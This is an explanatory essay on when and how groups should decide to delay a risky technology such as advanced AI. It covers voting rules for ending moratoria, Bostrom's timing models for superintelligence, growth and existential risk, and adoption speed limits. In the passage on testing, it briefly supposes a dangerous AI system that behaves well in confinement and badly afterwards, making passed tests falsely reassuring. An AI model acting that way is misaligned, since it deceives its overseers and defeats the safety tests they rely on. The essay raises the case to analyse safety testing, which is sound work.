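| Members who gain | Chance | Total payoff from launching | Majority decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | −3 | Refuse |
| One | 3/8 | 3 | Refuse |
| Two | 3/8 | 9 | Launch |
| Three | 1/8 | 15 | Launch |

If they wait, each member can expect (3/8 × 9 + 1/8 × 15) ÷ 3 = 1.75, which is less than the 2 from launching now. Waiting gains each of them 0.125 on average, because they avoid a launch that would hurt all three. But it also loses each of them 0.375 on average, because three times in eight, two members block a launch that would gain the third 5, to spare themselves losses of 1 each. So all three would vote to launch today, although each would prefer to wait if the later choice were theirs alone.

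A lone decision-maker could ignore what they learned, but these three can't agree to do so, because once they know who gains, the majority will do what is best for itself.

Requiring fewer votes to launch would help here, but it would make things worse for a project with the opposite stakes, where each member gains 1 or loses 5.

| Decision | Value to each if they gain 5 or lose 1 | Value to each if they gain 1 or lose 5 |
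|---|---|---|
| Best choice without waiting | 2 (launch) | 0 (refuse) |
| Wait, then launch if one votes for it | 2.125 | −1.375 |
| Wait, then launch if two vote for it | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Wait, then launch only if all three vote for it | 0.625 | 0.125 |

Under simple majority, waiting is a mistake in both columns. If the stakes are reversed, two members who each gain 1 will outvote a third who loses 5. A group usually has to choose its voting rule before it knows which kind of project it will face.

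### Why a supermajority is usually better

In *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, Messner and Polborn (2012) worked out which voting rule such a group should adopt. In their model, an odd number of voters can launch a project in either of two periods. Voters know whether they would gain or lose in the current period, but in the main case they are equally likely to gain or lose in the next one, whatever their current position. If enough of them approve the project at the start, it runs for both periods and nobody can stop it. Otherwise they learn their new positions and vote again under the same rule. The sizes of a gain and a loss always add up to the same amount, say 10, and every split between the two is equally likely.

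A supermajority rule, which requires more than half of the votes by some margin, makes it harder to approve anything. But it can also lead to a launch that simple majority would have postponed, because it changes how people vote in the first period. Suppose the electorate is very large and a project gives winners 8 and losers −2 in each period. Someone who would lose today can expect −2 now and 3 later (the average of 8 and −2), so launching now is worth 1 to them. Under simple majority, the project has an even chance of passing next time, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and this voter prefers to wait. Under a two-thirds rule, the project would almost never pass next time, because only about half of the electorate would gain from it. Waiting is then worth almost nothing, so the voter accepts today's loss and votes to launch.

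The effect is the opposite for a bad project, in which winners gain 2 and losers lose 8. Someone who would gain today expects 2 − 3 = −1 from launching now, and would vote against it if a refusal were final. But under simple majority, waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × −3 = −1.5, because other people may well launch the project next time. The voter therefore supports a project they expect to lose from, because launching now at least secures today's gain. Under a two-thirds rule, a later launch is unlikely, so the same voter refuses.

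In the model, simple majority is the best rule if there is only one, final vote. If voters can postpone the decision, simple majority becomes the worst rule in the range from simple majority to unanimity, and the best rule requires between 7/11 (about 64 percent) and roughly two thirds of the votes. This result depends on people being unsure how a project will affect them later. If their positions hardly change, the best rule moves back towards simple majority. If winners always gained three times what losers lost, simple majority would be best with or without the option to wait.

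Messner and Polborn credit Hans Gersbach (1993) with the first example, also with three voters, of a group that would be better off if it could not wait. They found that such cases are common. With more than five voters, a single final vote by simple majority gives a better average result than allowing postponement under the best fixed rule. If the group must use the same voting rule whether or not it can wait, the option to wait makes it worse off at every majority requirement up to about three quarters, and is certain to help only from 13/16 (about 81 percent) upwards.

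In a very large electorate, most of the harm from postponement comes from using simple majority. On the scale used above, the paper's formulas give each voter an average of about 1.9 from a single final vote, almost the same from postponement with a supermajority rule, and only about 1.0 from postponement with simple majority.

The group can avoid the harm by setting a low requirement for launching at the start and a requirement of at least 7/11 after a postponement. Messner and Polborn doubt that this is usually feasible, since people could present an old proposal as a new one. Using two rules may be easier when the delay names a particular technology, because everyone then knows which decision they have postponed.

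### Voting again and again

Repeated voting in a legislature favours an irreversible launch, because members can vote again after a refusal but an approval is permanent. If there is an independent 20 percent chance each year that a majority will favour a launch, the chance of a launch within ten years is about 89 percent.

Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, model a large electorate that votes in each period on whether to remain in the European Union, which it can reconsider later, or leave, which it cannot. They suggest that their analysis also applies to building dams, developing land and giving up nuclear energy. In any period, leaving gives a voter either 1 or 0 and remaining gives everyone 0.5. The share of voters who would gain from leaving rises and falls with events such as recessions. Simple majority rule would be ideal if leaving were reversible. Because it isn't, the electorate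 should leave only when well over half would gain at the time, and in some circumstances it should never leave. For example, if 40 percent would gain on average, never leaving is best as long as a payoff in the next period is worth more than five sixths as much as the same payoff today.

If leaving is sometimes right, simple majority rule makes it too easy, because people vote on their current gains and losses and the rule gives no weight to keeping the choice open. If leaving is never right, the result can depend on what voters expect of one another. They refuse to leave if they expect everyone else to keep refusing. But if they expect a majority to vote to leave soon anyway, remaining a little longer gains them almost nothing, so those who would gain today from leaving vote for it, and the expected majority forms. This can happen even when every voter would prefer to remain permanently.

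A large enough supermajority requirement prevents this, because voters no longer expect an early exit. Setting the requirement too low can also do much more harm than setting it too high. The loss from a low requirement can grow without limit as people give more weight to the future. Where leaving is usually beneficial, a requirement that is too high does limited damage, because even some people who would lose from leaving today vote to leave rather than face a long wait for the next chance.

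Another remedy is to require majorities in two successive periods. After 51.9 percent voted to leave in the 2016 referendum, the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested a similar rule, with two popular votes at least two years apart followed by a 60 percent vote in the House of Commons. Moldovanu and Rosar (2019), in an earlier version of *Brexit*, show why a second vote helps. After a refusal, nobody can leave in the next period, so a vote in favour only makes leaving possible later. People who expect leaving later to turn out worse than remaining therefore have no immediate gain from voting for it, and the rush to leave never starts. When never leaving is best, requiring two successive majorities always produces that result, whether each requires just over half of the votes or many more, so nobody has to calculate the ideal threshold.

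The disadvantage of requiring two majorities is that a justified exit takes longer. Two simple majorities often do better than two supermajorities because a higher threshold makes it more likely that the process has to start again.

The 2021 version instead lets either side end the process by winning with a large enough margin. Nigel Farage, a leading campaigner for Brexit, suggested such a rule before the referendum when he said that a 52–48 result would be unfinished business but a two-thirds vote to remain would settle the matter. In the model, this rule also prevents the rush to leave if people care enough about the future. For a technology, however, the rule would let one lopsided vote turn a delay into a permanent refusal that later voters would have to respect.

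### When the group learns by trying

In these models, people learn how a project will affect them whether or not they launch it. In Strulovici's *Learning While Voting* (2010), a group learns only by trying a reform, which it can stop at any time, as with a limited release or a field trial during a delay. Members who benefit from the reform discover this at random times while it is running. Those who have not yet discovered a benefit grow steadily more doubtful that they will.

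Sharing control over whether to keep a reform makes people less willing to try it. A majority may keep the reform permanently after some members learn that they lose from it, which Strulovici calls the "loser trap", or a doubtful majority may abandon it after others learn that they gain, which he calls "winner frustration". In one of his numerical examples, the reform yields an average of 10 to those it suits and nothing to the rest, while the status quo yields 1 to everyone. Someone deciding alone would continue the trial until their chance of benefiting fell to 1 percent. A very large group would stop at about 10 percent, where the reform's expected immediate payoff is no better than the status quo, because its members vote as if learning had no value when no individual can expect to act on what they learn.

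Groups can also test too much when trials reveal harm instead of benefits. Members who have not yet suffered an accident may continue for too long because they ignore the losses of those who have. Dangerous technology is closer to this case, so it would be a mistake to conclude that groups always test too little.

Strulovici shows that, in settings where trials reveal benefits, a group can get the best result by gradually raising the number of votes needed to continue a reform, on a schedule fixed at the outset. The reform then survives only if enough people have found that it suits them. This fails if members can reset the requirement at each vote, because whoever controls that vote will set it to suit themselves.

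People may also do worse than predicted under a rule that is optimal in theory. In *Collective experimentation*, Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019) tested a simple version of the problem in the laboratory. The rule that was best in theory barred votes during the middle of the trial, but groups did better under simple majority, which seems to be less affected by players' mistakes. This is some reason to be careful about fixing a procedure too rigidly.

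### Bargaining, shared harm and people without a vote

Bargaining could solve much of the problem. When only one of the three people gains 5, that person could pay each of the others slightly more than 1 and still keep almost 3. The group would then launch whenever the total payoff was positive, and waiting would be worth 2.125 to each person, more than launching now. *The Option to Wait in Collective Decisions* (Messner and Polborn, 2008) excludes such payments because people may not know how much others stand to gain and the law may forbid buying votes. Governments can offer one another money or trade concessions more openly, although each has a reason to exaggerate its losses.

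The problem also disappears if the three people always gain or lose together, because they would then agree once they had learned the truth, and waiting would be worth 2.5 to each of them. Shared control is therefore a smaller obstacle when the danger would harm every member than when some members would profit at the expense of others.

Messner and Polborn count only the voters when they say that society can be better off without the option to wait. Counting people without a vote can reverse that conclusion. Suppose a fourth person without a vote loses 10 from any launch. If the three voters wait, the chance of a launch falls from 100 to 50 percent, which cuts the fourth person's expected loss from 10 to 5. The voters together lose only 0.75 by waiting, but they would still prefer to launch now.

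Future generations are in the fourth person's position, and nobody can bargain with them. In Messner and Polborn's model, the same people vote in both periods, but after a long delay the electorate would include people who are now children or not yet born. Today's voters might launch early to prevent those people from making the decision. In an earlier model by Glazer (1989), which Messner and Polborn discuss, voters favour a long-lasting project partly because it takes power away from the next electorate.

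### Voting to end a delay

Members of a treaty body or legislature should agree on the rule for ending a delay while they still don't know who will profit from a launch. Once they know, the likely winners will want a low voting threshold for ending the delay, and the likely losers will want a high one. The rule also needs protection from later change. If a simple majority can repeal a two-thirds requirement, it can then end the delay without two-thirds support.

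A two-thirds majority is a reasonable starting point for approving a launch, but the figure comes from a model in which large gains are as common as large losses. If the losers would lose much more than the winners would gain, the requirement should be higher. A treaty body that decides by consensus sets the highest possible requirement, since every state has a veto. This protects a state that would suffer badly, but it also lets a state with little to lose block a launch that would greatly benefit the others. Requiring two votes, far enough apart for new evidence to appear, offers some protection without giving every member a veto.

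The requirement has to apply to the launch, not to the continuation of the delay. If a moratorium lapses unless two thirds of the members renew it, slightly more than one third can end it. Announcing a strict requirement for later while a simple majority can still launch today is also risky, because members who expect to gain on average may hurry to launch before the new rule takes effect. The body should therefore adopt the delay and the rule for ending it together. Even then, the rule binds only members, and a developer outside the agreement can launch however they vote.

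## What waiting costs, and how long a delay is worth it

In the illustration, waiting always lost 10, regardless of its length. Real losses grow with the length of the delay. People suffer or die because the technology isn't there to help them, other dangers continue to threaten everyone, and the benefits start later. People who agree on all the facts can still recommend very different delays because they count different losses.

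### What a year of delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers AI far more capable than any human, which might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, some 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, or between 7 and 8 percent of everyone alive.

Suppose the delay cut the chance that a launch would kill everybody from 2 percent to 1 percent. People alive today would avoid a 1 percent risk of dying from the launch but accept a risk of more than 7 percent of dying during the wait. This comparison overstates the harm of delay, since no technology would prevent every death from its first day. But if each death counts equally, the delay is better for existing people only if the technology would have prevented fewer than about one in seven of the deaths during the wait.

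Background risk is another reason not to delay AI, though perhaps a weak one. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, with similar figures for climate change and for other environmental damage, and a lower one for all natural causes combined. Together, these risks come to roughly 0.003 percent a year. The paper's guess is that a year of safety research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point, some 300 times as much. However, it gives a higher risk for other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, which a safe AI might help people control. Most of the background risk therefore comes from immature technologies, and estimates of it are little more than guesses.

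The harm done by delaying benefits depends on who would receive them. People who die during a ten-year delay miss the benefits entirely, while a civilization that lasts a million years goes without them for only ten of those years.

### The basic timing rule

The simplest timing model that Bostrom reviews weighs background risk against the risk of the launch. Only one thing matters in it, which is whether humanity reaches a safe future. Let *h* be the yearly rate of catastrophe from other causes, and *p*(*t*) the chance that a launch at time *t* would be a catastrophe. A successful launch ends all background risk. The chance of reaching safety by launching at time *t* is then

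e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

Waiting lowers the chance of surviving until the launch but raises the chance that the launch goes well. The best time to launch is when proportional growth in the chance of a good launch has slowed to *h*. If research reduces the launch risk at a constant rate *r*, the best time is when the risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*).

Suppose the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, while background risk is 0.1 percent a year. In the first year, the chance of a safe launch rises from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After about 29 years, the launch risk is 0.9 percent, and another year of research would gain no more than the background risk takes away.

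Someone in greater danger should launch sooner. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and cares only about surviving, would wait about 8 years instead of 29. The rule also implies that launching is eventually right, however dangerous it is. If background risk never falls, catastrophe is certain in the end, so even a launch with a 90 percent chance of failure is better than never launching. This conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing except the launch can reduce background risk.

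### A model for people alive today

Bostrom asks what would be best for existing people, leaving aside everyone who might be born later. Philosophers call this a *person-affecting* view, in contrast to an *impersonal* one that also counts possible future generations. He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With a chance *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if

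(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

The next step adds the option to wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. The launch risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a share *g* each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). This rate measures *safety productivity*, meaning how much a unit of research time reduces the risk of a launch. Life expectancy with a launch at time *t* is

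E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well, and then by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Getting there takes

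*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ].

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the risk is low enough that it is best to launch at once. This is almost the same as the basic rule, except that it uses a person's own chance of dying, 2.5 percent a year, instead of the danger to humanity as a whole. The small correction *m*₁ appears because people still sometimes die after a successful launch.

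| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 25% | 7.8% | 3.3 years | 6.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best delay is short when progress is either very slow or very fast. If research reduces the risk by 1 percent a year, waiting a year lowers it from 20 to 19.8 percent, while 2.5 percent of the people who are waiting die. If research reduces the risk by 90 percent a year, it falls to 2 percent after one year, and further waiting soon gains little. The best delay is longest at rates in between, when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to finish quickly.

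These optimal delays are less precise than they look. With a starting risk of 20 percent and 10 percent progress, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and launching at the best moment adds less than one year. Waiting five years gives about 1,094, a loss of roughly 2 percent. A small error in the estimated risk could easily matter more than that. Slow distribution hardly changes the best delay, which would still be about 0.7 years if the new medicine took ten years to reach anyone after the launch.

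### Impatience, caution and unequal prospects

In this model, discounting the future makes a longer delay worthwhile, although it usually makes people less willing to wait. This happens because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries away, while the years people would lose in a failed one are near. With a starting risk of 20 percent and 10 percent progress, discounting future years at 3 percent raises the best delay from 0.7 to 2.6 years. But if life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, launching at once is best again, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life.

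Each extra year of life also counts equally in the model, however many years a person already has. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. He therefore tries a version in which each extra year is worth less than the one before, at a rate he takes from health economics, and finds that the best delays are somewhat longer. In another version, safety progress varies by stage, and the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and pause briefly before launching it.

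The best delay also depends on how long a person has left to live. If the formula uses individual life expectancies, again with 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress, someone with 60 years left should want a delay of about 4 years. Someone with 10 years left should want to launch at once, even if the risk were as high as 48 percent. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose, and concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay for society.

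In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that this calculation omits most of what people care about. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of annihilation in exchange for a thousand years of life. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk on everyone's behalf without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, an issue Bostrom doesn't discuss. Bostrom does say that his calculation covers only one part of ethics and supports no particular policy, partly because efforts to bring about a pause can backfire.

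That reply answers the charge of recklessness better than the charge about preferences. The model is meant to measure what is good for existing people, and what they want for their descendants is arguably part of that. The model also treats a 20 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of one person in five, because both have the same effect on average life expectancy. Anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is much worse, because it could leave nobody to carry on humanity, has a reason to wait longer than the model implies.

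### Counting future people

Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that an impersonal view justifies much longer delays if they reduce existential risk. He estimated that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of that time, whereas extinction loses all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

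This comparison assumes that the delay lowers *total* risk, including background risk. The basic timing rule is therefore the right one for someone with an impersonal view, and in the earlier example it gave a wait of 29 years. The best wait for existing people is 0.7 years. Waiting 29 years instead raises humanity's chance of reaching safety from about 81 to 96 percent, but it reduces the life expectancy of people alive today from about 1,121 to 692 years, because roughly half of them would die before the launch. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian, unlike one who counts everybody, would have to balance speed against safety.

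Some critics question whether the argument for delay applies to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nothing behind, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build a large and flourishing civilization. Utilitarians are supposed to care about wellbeing regardless of species. The critics say that utilitarians who regard replacement by AI as a loss comparable to extinction must be giving special value to human successors, which utilitarianism doesn't justify. They add that every generation dies and leaves the world to others anyway. Without a preference for human successors, delay would mainly affect people alive today, many of whom would benefit from speed.

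Defenders of delay reply that AI systems might not be conscious, in which case their civilization could contain no wellbeing. Even if AI systems pursue goals, that may not give them interests that matter morally. Defenders also argue that future humans are more likely than AI systems to value what we value, because they will share our genes and much of our culture. The critics answer that people will train AI systems on human writing, that few advocates of delay have argued in any detail that such systems would lack consciousness, and that an AI civilization could just as well turn out better than ours.

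Both sides tend to overlook how small the loss from a delay is compared with the possible gain. Suppose an AI civilization would be worth *k* times as much as a human one, the future lasts a billion years, and a ten-year delay lowers the chance of replacement by one percentage point. The delay gains 0.01 × (1 − *k*) of the future's value and loses ten years in a billion, so it is worthwhile unless *k* is above 0.999999. A utilitarian who thinks *k* is equally likely to be 0 or 1.5 should expect 0.75 and favour the delay. If the expected value of *k* is greater than 1, the same reasoning counts against preventing replacement at all. The interests of existing people settle the matter only if the expected value is almost exactly 1. The critics are right that the usual argument for delaying AI needs a premise about *k*, but being unsure about *k* is not a reason to set it at 1.

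### When faster growth is safer

All these models are about delaying a single launch while everything else continues. Slowing technology in general is different, and can make a catastrophe more likely. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a world in which the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology. Reaching a later level means passing through all the earlier ones, so slower progress means more years exposed to the danger at each level.

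For example, suppose a society will spend 50 years at a level of development where the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, then 50 years at a level where it is 0.5 percent, before the risk becomes negligible. Its chance of surviving both periods is about 74 percent. Developing twice as fast raises this to about 86 percent, even though the more dangerous period begins sooner. If the society stops at either level, catastrophe is eventually certain. If the risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so in this simple model faster growth never lowers the chance of long-term survival.

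The simple model gives no reason to expect that later technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find one in rising wealth. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. Danger first rises with technology and then falls as safety spending catches up. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern some economists have described for pollution. If relative risk aversion is above 1, the danger falls fast enough to leave a positive chance of surviving indefinitely.

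In their example, the danger is now 0.1 percent a year and keeps rising for about 25 years before it falls. The chance of long-term survival is then about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The result can fail when a policy does not speed up everything that affects risk evenly, and many real policies do not. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety tools improve at a rate that does not depend on other technology. Speeding up the other technology can then turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. Conversely, delaying only the dangerous technology can reduce risk, because safety research continues in the meantime. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that holding back dangerous biotechnology while supporting vaccines may well do more good than changing the pace of all research. The distinction is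 less clear for a technology such as advanced AI, which might speed up most other research, so delaying it could slow vaccines too.

The result may also fail for transition risk, where the danger comes from developing a technology rather than having it. Suppose doubling the pace of development multiplies the yearly danger by some factor. Development takes half as long, so total risk rises if the factor is above two and falls if it is below two. Good policy can make faster growth safer even when the factor is somewhat above two, because people respond to the higher danger by spending more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their equations overstate this effect, because in them one safety measure protects against many experiments at once.

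Finally, they assume that governments trade off consumption and safety sensibly. If policy is bad enough for long enough, faster growth can increase total risk. Whether present governments are that bad is an empirical question outside the model.

### Growth against survival

The economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, models a planner who decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but has the same chance of causing extinction every year. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

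As a simplified example, suppose a year of life is now worth four times a year's consumption, and consumption then doubles. A year of life becomes worth about 4.7 times the new annual consumption if relative risk aversion is 1, and 9 times if it is 2. In the second case, further growth quickly becomes a poor reason to risk death, so the planner should stop much earlier than in the first.

The planner accepts far more total risk if AI also lowers death rates. More consumption is a weak reason for rich people to risk their lives, but a longer life is a much stronger one. In both Jones's model and Bostrom's, most of the case for speed therefore depends on medicine.

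Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that in Jones's models, total risk depends only on how far development goes before it stops, not on how fast it goes. Delay would therefore make AI safer only if someone used the time to lower the yearly chance of extinction.

### Which assumptions change the answer most

The two timing formulas give very different delays for the same launch. The starting risk in this table is always 20 percent.

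| What the decision-maker counts | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, who would live 1,400 years | None | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| Existing people, who would live 60 years | None | 11 years | 4.1 years |
| Humanity's survival, with background risk of 0.1% a year | 79 years | 29 years | 7.1 years |
| Humanity's survival, with background risk of 0.003% a year | 420 years | 62 years | 12 years |

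Whether to count future people makes the largest difference when safety research is slow. At 1 percent progress, the best choice is to launch at once under one view and to wait for centuries under another. At 50 percent, every row gives a delay of between 2 and 12 years, so people with opposed ethical views could agree to wait two years and then reassess.

For those who count only existing people, much depends on how good a successful launch would be. The second row covers a technology that extends the average remaining life from 40 to 60 years. It also covers someone who could live for 1,400 years but would value that only 1.5 times as much as living for 40 years. Haggstrom's average person may be closer to the second row than to the first. For those who count humanity's survival, background risk matters more. Reducing that risk in other ways, such as preventing wars and pandemics, would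 make a long delay safer.

The starting risk matters less than public debate about it might suggest. With 10 percent progress, raising the starting risk from 20 to 50 percent adds about 8.7 years to the delay in every row. That is a large change for someone who would otherwise wait 0.7 years, but not for someone who would wait 62.

The longest delays are also the least believable. A 420-year delay would require people to enforce it the whole time and research to keep reducing the remaining risk by the same share every year.

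## Whether extra time produces useful knowledge

The timing formulas assume that research keeps making a launch safer during a delay. Whether it does depends on where the knowledge comes from. As with the forest plant and the offshore oil field, people can learn some things by waiting and others only by acting, which here means building and using the technology. A delay allows study but prevents use, so it can stop people from learning what they are waiting to find out.

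In the original illustration, launching at once was worth 40, waiting and learning the truth 70, and waiting without learning 30. Suppose that only use can reveal whether the technology is harmful, and that releasing a share *s* of it for one period is enough to find out. Nobody can recall that share, while the 10 lost by waiting applies only to the rest. A partial release is then worth

80 − 40*s* − 10(1 − *s*) = 70 − 30*s*.

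Releasing a tenth of the technology is worth 67, more than twice as much as a complete delay, which produces no knowledge. Partial release doesn't work for every technology. An engineered organism won't stay within a tenth of its range, and some harms appear only once almost everyone uses a product.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are visible, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

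Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe the same difficulty for governments facing advanced AI. Rules made too early may stifle useful work or lock in a poor design, while rules made too late may miss the chance for meaningful control. *Radical Optionality* adds that earlier transformative technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to widespread use, whereas AI advances in months. The time between too early and too late may therefore be short.

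Delaying a technology prolongs the stage at which it is easy to change, but doesn't by itself make its effects easier to foresee. Longer study of the first motor cars would probably have revealed the danger of collisions but not the growth of suburbs, which depended on what millions of drivers later chose to do. One way to soften the dilemma is to keep the alternatives in use and spread the technology slowly enough that its effects appear while people can still switch back.

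### How fast to adopt while the harms are unknown

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back, and the damage in those sectors is greater the more capable the technology has become.

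In the model, people learn at the same speed no matter how many sectors have adopted the new technology. Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. In the numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability therefore falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

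The example also assumes that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60. The new technology should be adopted more slowly here when it improves faster, because the possible damage grows with its capabilities and because rapid growth makes a few years of delay matter less. When damage is small compared with output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

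Much of the value of waiting depends on the assumption that people can learn whether a technology is safe before anyone uses it. With the 2.6 percent technology, the paper's formula has no sector switching for about the first 18 years, yet the absence of a disaster in that time still counts as evidence of safety. If harm could appear only where the technology was in use, people would learn nothing from those years. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. They leave the case for experimenting in a few sectors to future work.

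In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo classify this as learning by waiting and contrast it with research in which people learn by doing, including Joshua Gans's *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). If knowledge comes from adoption, going slowly delays the discovery of harms as well as the benefits. That is a reason to adopt sooner, at least where users could still switch back.

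Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for learning both from waiting and from use, and the two can depend on each other. A drug's side effect may appear only after years of use, so neither a long wait without patients nor a month of treating thousands of them would reveal it. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but gives harm less weight relative to gains than society does. The regulator does not know how the company learns or how biased it is.

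Their solution is an "adaptive speed limit", which caps the scale of the technology and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the maximum at the path it would choose with its own information. A company this eager will go slower than the limit only if it has seen bad news or wants to wait for news that might be bad, so its caution also benefits society. They prove that no other rule guarantees a better result in the worst case. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, it is also the only such rule that a regulator would never have reason to replace later.

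The result shows what form a good rule takes, but not how fast the company should be allowed to go. A regulator who learns mostly by waiting should set a low limit and raise it over time, while one who learns mostly from use should allow some use early. The guarantee also depends on the company being biased towards moving too fast. A company that would bear all the harm and gain little of the benefit would move too slowly, and a speed limit would not help.

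### Research on a finished system

Research may also be much more productive at some stages than at others. In the single-phase timing formula, the risk of a launch falls by the same share every year, but Bostrom also has a multiphase model in which the rate changes. He expects moderate progress before a system is ready to launch, because researchers have to work with weaker predecessors and theories about what is coming. Once the system exists, they can examine it directly, test it in confinement and use its abilities to speed up their work, so he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress. After the easiest problems are solved, he expects progress to return to its earlier rate for several years and then become very slow.

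To illustrate with invented rates, suppose the launch risk is 20 percent when the system first exists, then falls at 90 percent a year for three months and at 50 percent a year for the following year, reaching 5.6 percent. If progress then slows to 10 percent a year, people who count only existing lives should launch, because at that rate waiting is worthwhile for them only while the risk is above 19 percent. Spending the same 15 months before the system existed, with the risk falling at 10 percent a year, would have lowered it only to 17.5 percent.

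The best pause in Bostrom's scenarios often lasts months or a few years. In many, it is also best to hurry through the earlier stage to reach the productive one sooner. He summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where the system would normally take five years to build, the best launch date is only 1.3 years from the start.

Bostrom gives plausible reasons, but no data, for expecting a burst of progress once researchers can study the finished system. The idea applies well to a vaccine, because clinical trials need the actual vaccine, but poorly to a scheme to cool the climate, because nobody can examine the complete system until it is running. It also requires that the finished system be safe to keep while researchers study it.

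### Launching on evidence instead of on a date

A fixed pause ends on the same day whatever researchers have found. In his testing model, Bostrom replaces it with a policy of launching the system when the evidence is good enough. The system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Research then lowers the risk, and researchers run a new test each time it has fallen by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails a test 30 percent of the time.

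The average risk falls from 50 to 40 percent by the first test. Under Bayes' rule, it is then 24 percent after a pass and 64 percent after a failure. Research lowers the risk by another fifth by the second test. The estimate is 13 percent after two passes, but still 56 percent after two failures despite the safety work. The best policy is therefore to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing.

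These tests identify terrible systems much better than they separate fairly safe ones. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten, so it would take many tests to tell them apart. Bostrom calculates only small gains from testing, partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and insensitive. He also stresses that tests have value only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. The model assumes that a dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. If such a system behaved well in confinement and badly afterwards, a series of passes would be falsely reassuring.

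### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Regulators may have to set terms for a delay before they know how much the research will achieve. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines this for advanced AI. The starting point is a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. As Gan summarises them, they offer four ways to slow down the leading companies:

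- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced systems, with all computing power serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent;
- a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, for example models nine months behind the latest;
- a maximum risk, for example a 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

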